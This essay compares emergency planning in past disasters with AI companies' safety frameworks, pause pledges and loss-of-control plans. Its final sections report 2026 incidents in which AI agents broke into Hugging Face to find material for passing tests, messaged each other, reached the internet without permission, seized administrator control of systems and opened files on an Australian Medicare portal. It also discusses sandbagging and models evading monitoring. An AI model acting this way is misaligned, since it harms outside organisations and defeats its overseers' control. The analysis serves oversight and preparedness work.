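South Korea's plans had failed five years earlier. In 2015 a single traveller brought MERS into the country, where 186 people caught it and 38 died. According to *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*, South Korea had set up a division for public health crises in 2007 and had a national plan with instructions for each phase of an outbreak. But *Infectious disease-related laws* reports that MERS was not on the legal list of infectious diseases when doctors confirmed the first cases. Government auditors also found that investigators had started tracing its spread late and stopped too early.

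The National Assembly then changed the law. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* describes an amendment on publishing information during an outbreak, and *COVID-19 Case Tracking System in Quarantine Policy* explains that officials also gained access to records of where people had been. Laboratories could now use new tests in an emergency before full approval.

Officials had some practice with the new arrangements before COVID-19. In 2018 another traveller arrived with MERS, and *The Korean 3T Practice* credits the reformed system with containing it. Reuters later reported that, in December 2019, officials had held a table-top exercise in which a family came back from China with an unknown pneumonia.

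When the coronavirus arrived weeks later, Korean companies quickly developed test kits. The country built up more than 18 laboratories and 633 testing sites that could test over 20,000 people a day, according to *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development*. Some of the sites were drive-through clinics, which health workers improvised. The country was also lucky that the first big outbreak spread through a church that could supply a list of its members, many of them young.

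South Korea is good evidence that experience can improve a plan, since the country, the agency and the type of virus were much the same in the MERS and COVID-19 outbreaks. But people also remembered MERS and readily wore masks, so the new laws explain only part of the improvement. The laws also reduced privacy by letting investigators see prescriptions and medical records as well as people's movements.

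### A research protocol approved in advance

When a new disease appears, doctors need to know who is most at risk and how the illness develops. They learn this by recording the same facts about many patients, but an ethics committee normally has to approve the study first. If approval takes six weeks and infections double every three or four days, the outbreak will have grown more than a thousandfold before the study can start.

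ISARIC, an international research network, wrote a study protocol in advance for any new infection, with standard forms for recording cases and obtaining consent. *Long Covid in adults discharged from UK hospitals after Covid-19* dates the protocol to 2012, but *Non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug use and outcomes of COVID-19* dates it to 2009. The World Health Organization's ethics committee approved it in April 2013. British researchers activated it on 17 January 2020, two weeks before the UK confirmed its first cases. *Liver injury in hospitalized patients with COVID-19* reports that by June 2022 researchers had data on more than 900,000 hospital patients in 64 countries.

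Unlike the British influenza planners, ISARIC had not assumed any particular disease. Its members had also used the protocol in small outbreaks, such as the monkeypox cases in Britain in 2018. They had promised only that the protocol would produce information about patients, and others would have to find the treatments.

### Cyclones in Bangladesh

In November 1970 a cyclone killed about 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. The new country's government and its Red Crescent society set up the Cyclone Preparedness Programme in response, in 1972 or 1973. *Building Resilience from the Grassroots* describes 76,000 volunteers in 3,801 village units, each with ten women and ten men. When a storm approaches, the volunteers go round their villages warning people with megaphones, loudspeakers and hand-held sirens. Once the government advises people to leave, they help children and frail, disabled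 or pregnant residents reach cyclone shelters. The volunteers live in the villages they serve, so nobody has to bring them in by road.

Cyclone deaths in Bangladesh have fallen enormously. *A comprehensive review on sustainable coastal zone management in Bangladesh* gives 3,500 deaths for Cyclone Sidr in 2007, fewer than 10 for Fani in 2019 and about 20 for Amphan in 2020. The volunteers can't account for the whole decline, because their programme was already nearly twenty years old when the cyclone of April 1991 struck. *Increasing the provision of mental health care for vulnerable, disaster-affected people* puts the death toll from that cyclone at around 139,000.

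Many villagers in Bangladesh had nowhere safe to go during the 1991 cyclone. Bern and colleagues later surveyed households containing 1,123 people and found that everyone who reached a concrete or brick building survived, while nearly 22% of the others died. A warning is of limited use to someone who lives in a bamboo house on flat land, and Bangladesh built many more shelters afterwards. Some people still don't use them, as *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing* discusses.

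The storms also differed. Fani and Amphan came ashore in India and had weakened by the time they reached Bangladesh, so they are weak evidence of how the country would cope with another storm like the one in 1970. Sidr is a fairer comparison with the 1991 cyclone. The geographer Bimal Kanti Paul argued in 2009 that Sidr killed fewer people partly because of where and when it landed and because its surge was brief. *Relationality* says only that the programme has "at least anecdotally" been a key reason for the lower death tolls. That caution is reasonable, but deaths fell about fortyfold between the 1991 cyclone and Sidr, both very powerful storms, and the timing of the surge seems unlikely to explain the whole drop.

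### Fukushima Daini

The Fukushima Daini nuclear plant is 12 kilometres from Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactors melted down in March 2011. TEPCO owned both plants and the same agency regulated them, which allows the kind of comparison that Clarke never made systematically. All four of Daini's reactors were running when the earthquake struck, according to *The Heroic Mission to Save Fukushima Daini*. The tsunami flooded the pumps that carried heat to the sea, and three reactors lost their normal cooling. But one of the plant's outside power lines still worked, so the operators could read their instruments.

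The plant's superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, had to get electricity to the pumps. According to Sakurai (2013), workers replaced a damaged motor on 13 March and received a generator vehicle and a portable transformer, but the plant had also lost its cables. Masuda posted men two metres apart, so carrying a 200-metre length took a hundred people. In about a day they carried and connected some 9 kilometres of cable, which was so heavy that it cut into their shoulders. All four reactors had reached cold shutdown by 15 March.

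No plan called for this. An admiring opinion article in HuffPost (2014) credits the staff with applying their emergency procedures flexibly, and their training must have helped them decide what to connect. But TEPCO had underestimated the tsunami at Daini as well and had not stored the cable or spare motors there.

Daini's staff were also luckier. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2012) describes the plant as less heavily damaged than Daiichi, and because the earthquake came on a Friday afternoon, there were plenty of people on site to carry cable. Masuda led them very well, but Daini still had a working power line and Daiichi had lost power, so nobody knows how the two plants' managers would have done in each other's place.

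### Japan Airlines flight 516

On 2 January 2024, Japan Airlines flight 516 landed at Haneda airport in Tokyo and hit a Coast Guard aircraft that had stopped on the runway. Five of the six people on the smaller plane died. All 379 people on the airliner escaped before fire destroyed it.

According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024), the airliner came to rest at 5:48 p.m. Its intercom, loudspeakers and evacuation alarm were not working, so the captain shouted his order to evacuate. Crew opened the two front doors at about 5:51, and about 340 to 350 people left through them. Attendants saw fire outside five of the other six exits, so they kept those doors shut and guarded them. The attendant at the remaining door, at the back on the left, had heard no order. The smoke was getting worse, so she checked outside for flames and leaking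 fuel, opened the door at about 5:55 and got another 20 to 30 people out. The captain searched the cabin and left last, at 5:58. By the board's times, everyone was out about ten minutes after the aircraft stopped, not the 18 minutes reported in early press accounts such as The Independent's *A timeline of key moments leading to Japan planes colliding*.

The cabin crew of JL516 followed the airline's manual when they kept the five doors shut, although Halldale's *JL516 Evacuation Analysis Drives Cabin Crew Training Changes in Japan* (2026), an article in the training trade press, calls this a departure from procedure. The manual requires attendants to check for fire before opening a door and to keep passengers away from an unsafe one. It also lets them start an evacuation on their own if no order comes and there is fire, a fuel leak or severe damage. The attendant at the back was therefore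 following the plan, which covered what she should do if she heard nothing from the captain. At Grenfell Tower, by contrast, nobody had trained the first commander to decide when the usual advice no longer applied.

All the crew had practised evacuations within the previous year, but some of their four megaphones made no sound, and the others could hardly be heard over an engine that would not shut down. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation* (2025) describes tests of the same type of megaphone in a similar cabin, which investigators were still analysing. On his search, the captain found a few passengers who had stayed near their seats because the crew had first told them to keep low and wait. Firefighter Shinnosuke Naruse recalls in The Japan News' *Japanese Firefighter Recalls Scene of 2024 Haneda Plane Crash* (2026) that some people stood dazed beside the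 burning aircraft until he left his truck to lead them away.

Several of the factors that investigators said may have prevented serious injuries in the evacuation were luck: the cabin was intact, the aircraft stopped upright, and the fire took about ten minutes to reach the inside. According to Halldale, the fire got in within two minutes of the last person leaving.

### The hill and the centre at Kamaishi

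In Kamaishi, a port on Japan's north-eastern coast, drills helped save hundreds of children in the 2011 tsunami but probably also contributed to the deaths of many adults.

Kamaishi's schools spent about 10 hours a year on disaster lessons. Teachers finished a tsunami manual in March 2010, and all 14 elementary and junior high schools adopted it, according to *Disaster Management Education in Kamaishi*, from the Consulate-General of Japan in Atlanta. Toshitaka Katada, the professor who advised them, told pupils to distrust preconceived ideas, do everything they could, and take the lead in evacuating. His advice was useful in the 2011 tsunami because the official hazard map put two schools in the Unosumai district outside the flood zone, and the first warning predicted a wave of only 3 metres for that coast.

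After the earthquake, pupils at the district's junior high school ran for high ground, shouting that a tsunami was coming. Children at the elementary school next door had gathered on the third floor, but they came down and joined the older pupils. They all kept climbing when the place they had used in drills looked unsafe, and the sea later flooded that place. The Government of Japan (2020) reports that 570 pupils covered 1.6 kilometres in half an hour and survived. The tsunami destroyed both schools. One survivor credited the drills, recalling that her body reacted as soon as she thought of the hills.

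Many of the district's adults went to its new disaster prevention centre, which stood on low ground. The city intended the centre as a place to stay after a disaster, and its official tsunami refuge was up a hill. But the climb was hard for older residents, so organizers had held tsunami drills at the centre to get more people to come. The last was on 3 March 2011, eight days before the tsunami. The city later estimated that about 160 people died there. Good attendance at the drills had not meant that they were preparing people well.

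The press called the children's escape the "Kamaishi Miracle", and *The School Education to Improve the Disaster Response Capacity* (Katada and Kanai, 2016) attributes it to the lessons. Katada was assessing his own programme, though, and many schools elsewhere on the coast got their pupils to safety without it. But at Okawa elementary school in Ishinomaki, teachers kept children in the playground for most of an hour, and 74 pupils died or went missing.

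Goto, Mikami and Nakabayashi (2012) observe in *Fact-Finding about the Evacuation from the Unexpectedly Large Tsunami* that almost 20,000 people died across the region, although its preparedness was thought to be relatively high. According to Land Portal, local governments held evacuation drills every year, but hazard maps and warnings had underestimated the wave.

### The boats of Manhattan

Ferries, tugs and private boats carried people away from the tip of Manhattan on 11 September 2001, after the attack on the World Trade Center closed the subways, bridges and tunnels. They moved an estimated 300,000 to 500,000 people in about nine hours. The sociologists James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, who interviewed many of those involved, found that nobody had a plan for such an evacuation. Boat operators began on their own, and the Coast Guard then radioed for all available boats and helped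 direct them.

The boatlift supports Quarantelli and Dynes's view that relationships count for more than the written plan. The captains knew the harbour and one another, and many of them carried people across the water every day. They also had a calm, clear morning in one of the busiest harbours in the country. An unplanned response had much less chance of working at the Macondo well, where engineers first had to design the equipment.

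### Evidence on exercises

Successful responders often credit their drills. Survivors' accounts are weak evidence that drills work, because people who drilled and died can't be interviewed. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* selected 29 papers and described exercises as an excellent tool for improving planning and response, but called for more rigorous evaluation. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* started with 439 studies and kept 15. One of the 15 covered 31 table-top exercises at American health departments and drew its evidence from participants' own evaluations, debriefs and reports written afterwards.

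*Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* describes how other researchers test participants' knowledge before and after an exercise or observe them with a checklist. These methods can show that participants learned something and feel more confident, but not that fewer people will die in the next emergency.

Better evidence would be hard to get. If 200 hospitals each faced a mass-casualty incident once in 20 years, researchers would have about ten incidents a year to study, no two alike. The hospitals that ran the most emergency exercises would probably also have more money and better managers.

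Individual cases suggest that the value of an exercise depends on what people rehearse and whether anyone fixes the faults. In Unosumai, residents practised going to the wrong building. Louisiana corrected its highway plan after Hurricane Ivan and evacuated New Orleans far more smoothly a year later. British officials found serious faults during Exercise Cygnus but left most of them uncorrected.

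### The successes and failures compared

The table applies the five checks from the opening section to six successes and six failures. It leaves out Manhattan, which had no plan to check.

| Case | People and equipment in place | Assumed a bad day | Exercised and corrected | Authority to act | Limits admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Successes* | | | | | |
| South Korea, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
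| ISARIC protocol, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Bangladesh, 2007 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Fukushima Daini, 2011 | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Flight 516, 2024 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kamaishi schools, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Failures* | | | | | |
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| New Orleans buses, 2005 | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |
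| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Grenfell Tower, 2017 | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| British influenza strategy, 2020 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each case ended, so hindsight has probably made the successes look better and the failures worse. Even so, the two groups differ most clearly in authority and exercises. In all six successes, somebody close to the emergency could act without waiting, and in four of them people had rehearsed under demanding conditions and fixed what went wrong. None of the failures had that kind of rehearsal. Authority isn't enough by itself, though, since BP could start its response to the Macondo blowout at once but had no quick way to close the well.

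The amount of equipment available is a weaker guide to whether an emergency plan will work than it seemed after the Exxon Valdez spill. New Orleans had hundreds of buses when Hurricane Katrina struck, and the Gulf had a huge number of skimmers during the Deepwater Horizon spill, but both responses fell short. The crew of Japan Airlines flight 516 evacuated their passengers using their voices.

Recent experience helped in South Korea and Bangladesh, but it isn't essential. The last great tsunami to hit Kamaishi before 2011 came in 1933, long before the pupils were born, and airline crews practise for crashes that hardly any of them will ever see. In both cases regular training took the place of experience, though it may be a poorer substitute where nobody knows what the emergency will look like.

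The successful plans also promised less. They required people to open a safe door, climb a hill, warn the neighbours or fill in a form. The fishermen at Sawmill Bay also picked a job they could finish, whereas Alyeska had promised to recover 65% of a vast slick. This is a reason to write modest plans, but it also makes the comparison less fair, because easy jobs succeed more often regardless of the planning.

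The size of the hazard, not wealth, helps explain the difference between the two groups. Daini and Daiichi differ in only one column of the table, and the tsunami did far more damage at Daiichi. All six failures happened in rich countries, while Bangladesh, where preparations worked in 2007, was poor.

The choice of cases is another problem. These successes are famous because disaster came close. A plan that stops an emergency early gets little attention, and so does a bad plan that nobody needs. Small differences in timing can also move a case from one half of the table to the other. If the fire on flight 516 had reached the cabin five minutes sooner, passengers at the back of the aircraft would probably have died, even though the crew had the same manual and training. Investigators would then be asking why the megaphones failed and why it took three minutes to open a door.

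## What AI companies and governments have promised to do in an emergency

Nobody has yet had to deal with a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, so anyone planning for one, like Clarke's planners, has no experience of the disaster they are writing about. Since 2023, several AI companies have published promises to hold back a model if it becomes too dangerous. Governments and researchers have also begun to plan for what happens if a company holds back a model too late.

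### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on dangerous abilities in its most advanced, or "frontier", models. METR, a research organization that tests such models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed by December 2025.

Most companies' plans follow the same sequence. The company names a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, carry out major cyberattacks or automate AI research. It then tests whether any of its models has reached the threshold. If one has, the company must add safeguards, such as blocking dangerous requests and protecting the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company halts the model's release, its development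 or both.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request, because a determined attacker may find a way round the refusals. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results and recommends safeguards, which must be in place before release. A model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat would reach the "Critical" threshold and need safeguards even during development.

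The evaluation therefore triggers the response, which is to stop training the model. This is easier than recovering 65% of an oil slick, which takes boats and skimmers, and the main doubt is whether anyone would give the order to stop.

### When companies say they would halt

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Nine of the twelve frameworks METR compared had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. Amazon, xAI and the South Korean company Naver had conditions only for halting a release. This gap is serious because a model that can break into computers might do so while its developer is still training or testing it.

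Meta made the most direct commitment, saying "we will stop development" if a model reached the company's critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk. Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that a model's general release would wait until "the appropriate corporate governance body" had approved the case for its safety. It said only that its response to a worrying test result might include putting development on hold.

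OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had "specified" adequate safeguards. That wording alone would let the company resume once it had written a standard, but the same document also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

One of OpenAI's triggers might also come late. A model counts as Critical for self-improvement if it speeds up AI research enough to produce a new generation about every four weeks, and if this pace can continue for several months. A company that waited three months to confirm that the pace would last would have built about three more generations. OpenAI included an earlier warning sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but people could argue for a long time about whether an agent qualified. In September 2026 the company said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it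 was safe, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. The leaders have the authority to order a halt but strong reasons not to, since the company could lose its place in the market. The director of the invented hospital, who would have to answer for the cancelled clinics, has the same problem on a smaller scale.

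OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must announce the change, judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and stay more cautious than the rival. These are sensible conditions, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. If every company stayed only slightly more cautious than the least careful one, that company would set the standard for all of them.

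### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. It promised to stop training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Collman, Rogero and Brewer found no such financial promise in the other four frameworks they examined. They criticized Anthropic for having deleted its financial promise by March 2025, though the company still promised to pause.

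Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies on published safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It added that tests often did not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could implement some of the strongest safeguards alone. Governments had also been slow to make rules that would bind everyone.

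Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told Time he worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Other critics replied that Anthropic could have foreseen the competition in 2023, and that a promise to pause matters only if the company keeps it when pausing hurts its business.

If Anthropic would never have kept its pledge, the old policy was closer to a fantasy document than the new one is, and the public is better off knowing that. The invented hospital also improved its plan by promising less, but it had to arrange ambulances as well. Nobody has yet arranged a substitute for the pause Anthropic had pledged.

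The condition about a lead is also weaker than it sounds. If every company adopted it, it could restrict only one of them at a time, and none in a close race. It could still matter when one company is clearly ahead. In September 2026 the blogger thezvi judged in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic had a clear lead, and suggested that it hold back its next top models until the end of the year unless a rival caught up.

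### OpenAI's call for safety cases

On 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Developers would have to produce "structured safety documentation", ideally a safety case, before continuing any such run on a frontier model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers use safety cases to justify building or releasing a model.

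A company using a capability threshold carries on unless a test reveals danger, while one using a safety case stops unless it can show that continuing is safe. The safety case is a big improvement if tests are likely to miss dangers. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

Even those industries have produced bad safety cases. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but an official review found the document full of errors, partly because the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe. An AI company could make the same mistake, especially if its own staff both write and approve the case.

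OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It states that the company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these judgments, but does not specify who else would.

OpenAI's most precise promise is about alarms during training and testing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests a serious security violation and staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds that a system called Control Room can stop research models from producing output within 35 seconds of an order.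 However, an hour could pass before staff give that order, and an AI agent can do a great deal in that time.

OpenAI has since asked its rivals to accept similar limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, describes a proposal that all developers show they have adequate safeguards at agreed thresholds before going further. This would address Anthropic's complaint about pausing alone, but OpenAI left the exact threshold open, so nothing would yet trigger the checks.

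### What companies must report

So far, the law has required AI companies to report incidents more than to stop what they are doing. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious harm.

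California's law, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls, even if nobody has been hurt. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

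These deadlines are better suited to learning from an incident than to containing it. A pandemic planner who heard about a new virus after 15 days would already be far behind. The reporting rules also don't specify what the authorities should do with an urgent report.

California also requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but mostly lets them decide how strict to make it. Companies can be fined for breaking their promises, so they reduce their risk by promising less. This discourages empty promises, but it may also discourage ambitious ones.

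OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European rules, outlines an incident response plan. Staff assess how severe an incident is, contain it, look for the cause and report it if the law requires. The outline does not specify the severity levels or who can order a shutdown, so outsiders cannot judge from it how well the plan would work. The governance framework covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. This legal threshold for severe risk is much lower than the one in OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework*, which covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

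### Plans for a loss of control

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report from the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found that no clear thresholds existed for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that developers agree in advance how to escalate a warning and regularly rehearse doing so. OpenAI's 2023 framework had already included "safety drills", according to *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*.

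Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *The Loss of Control Playbook* in November 2025. The playbook grades incidents by severity and duration. Much of its advice concerns prevention, such as limiting where organizations use an AI system, which tools the system can access and what it may do without permission. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes the playbook as thorough and more specific than earlier plans.

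Gruetzemacher's own scheme covers what to do once control is lost. He distinguishes accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, from cases where an AI system deliberately resists control. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market crashes. Against a hostile system, officials would escalate step by step, because it would adapt to whatever they did.

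He proposes three classes of response:

| Class | Against an accident | Against a hostile AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic off switches and human checkpoints | Closer monitoring and isolation of the system |
| 1 | National emergency limits on networks and computing | Network shutdowns and denial of computing power |
| 2 | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

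Gruetzemacher leaves out how anyone would detect and verify an incident. He thinks the response should still work even if both are done badly. This is hard to believe for the higher classes, because an official would want very good evidence before turning off a country's electricity. FEMA's crisis relocation plan also depended on a timely order.

His most practical suggestion is to secure food, medicines and backup power in advance so that a shutdown does less harm. This would make the shutdown easier to order, and the supplies would also be useful in an ordinary disaster. He admits that his scheme offers no response for cases where regaining control is impossible, and recommends prevention instead.

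Governments have published less detail. In February 2025 China revised its national emergency plan to include AI alongside risks such as epidemics and cyberattacks. That gives Chinese officials a reason to prepare, but they would still need a specific plan with triggers, staff and equipment.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries in November of that year and found that fewer than 30% of them, at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found especially clear gaps in emergency response, learning from incidents, and cross-border exercises. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The writers came from Chinese institutions and the conference itself, and contributors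 included staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent.

The researchers used only public information and excluded military uses of AI, so they may have missed secret plans. They may also have credited countries for arrangements that would fail in an emergency, as the Global Health Security Index did before COVID-19. But it would be surprising if many governments had rehearsed well for an AI emergency without telling anyone.

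### Whether the frameworks claim too much

Collman and colleagues think the frameworks' worst fault is unreasonable confidence. The companies list the dangers they can foresee but make little allowance for those they can't. They also rely on tests that can miss an ability, particularly if the model deliberately underperforms ("sandbagging"). None of the five companies said how likely its tests were to miss something, or how much risk it would accept after adding safeguards. NASA, by contrast, often publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would stop.

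OpenAI's top tier for loss of control is for a model so stealthy that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". The company can therefore hardly use monitoring to tell when a model has reached that tier. OpenAI calls its tiers exploratory and says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, which is a sensible way to use an unreliable test.

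Collman and colleagues want companies to publish probability estimates so that other people can challenge the estimates. Publishing them would not necessarily make the frameworks more honest. Alyeska's estimate of how rarely a huge spill would happen was reassuring, but anyone who saw it could at least have questioned it.

The best defence of the frameworks is that they are early drafts. OpenAI (2023) called its first one "a living document", and all twelve companies in METR's comparison had provided for updates. Some revisions have answered critics. Collman and colleagues judged OpenAI by its 2023 version, but in 2025 the company said it would treat a test result as the minimum a model could do, and added sandbagging to the abilities it studies. Collman and colleagues concede that new industries usually need decades of trial and error to learn good risk management, but they worry that an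 error with advanced AI could be too large to learn from.

Revisions can also remove protections, as Anthropic's did. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company was rewriting the framework, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A company that rewrites its rules just as a model is about to trigger them may be applying what it has learned, or it may be loosening them to accommodate the model. California requires large developers to publish their reasons within 30 days of a material change, which gives outsiders some chance of telling the two apart.

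## How AI emergency plans fared in the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to work through long tasks on their own) got into the computers of outside organizations during tests and training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed such cases, and eWeek called the problem industry-wide. The incidents caused no known injuries, but they forced the companies to decide whether to stop their models.

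OpenAI has described its incidents in enough detail for outsiders to compare its decisions with the timeline of events, but this is still a company's account of its own mistakes.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Between the 11th and 13th, agents in those tests compromised part of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were looking for material that would help them pass the tests.

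OpenAI's staff had already seen three warnings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In late May an internal team noticed that an agent was leaving messages for other agents and that some agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to one of the hacking tests, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared internal service. They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. Agents were on the internet again by 8 July.

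Hugging Face noticed the attack first. The company contained the intrusion, told the police and announced the incident on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

OpenAI's own alarm came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In between, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster. On 20 July OpenAI linked the attack to its agents and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the model family chiefly responsible, but on 29 July they found another version and shut that down too.

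As far as OpenAI's report shows, no written trigger led to these decisions. The company had outlined an incident response plan in its governance framework in May, but it started adding triggers based on severity and clarifying who could pause a test or isolate a system only after the attack. In June and July, staff apparently had to judge each alert for themselves.

The decision of 27 June may have seemed reasonable at the time, though it is easy to condemn in hindsight. A hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity, so the alert may have looked like a sign that the test was working, and nobody has published how many similar alerts were harmless. Restarting the tests on 7 July is harder to defend, because responders had just found that agents had taken over a system outside their task.

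METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated how the agents behaved, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes all three warnings and the company's entire response, the parts most relevant to OpenAI's emergency plan.

### The pauses of August

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from doing research that could run code or reach the internet, then restored this work one piece at a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. The company said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier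 research".

Part of this response had a written basis. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a model at the Critical level, and on 7 August the company decided that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. But the framework doesn't mention a two-week pause, and OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the framework, so the pause was largely ad hoc.

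Anthropic's partial pauses also look ad hoc. At the end of July, it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. In a 31 August post, the company said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In February, Anthropic had dropped its general pledge to pause, so this shows that a company may stop some work without having promised to, but outsiders could not have counted on it.

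Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, so the delay is not evidence that an emergency plan worked.

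### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorized access to an Australian Medicare portal and opened some private files. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the Australian authorities found no access to individuals' personal data.

No alarm went off when the intrusion happened in June. OpenAI discovered it 54 days later, on 11 August, during a review of its models' past activity that it had started after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government 30 days after that, on 10 September. Without the Hugging Face attack, Australia might never have learned of the portal intrusion.

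The 30 days OpenAI took to tell the portal's owner are harder to excuse than the 54 days it took to notice the incident, because the owner needed to know once OpenAI did. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, though it is unclear whether this one would have qualified.

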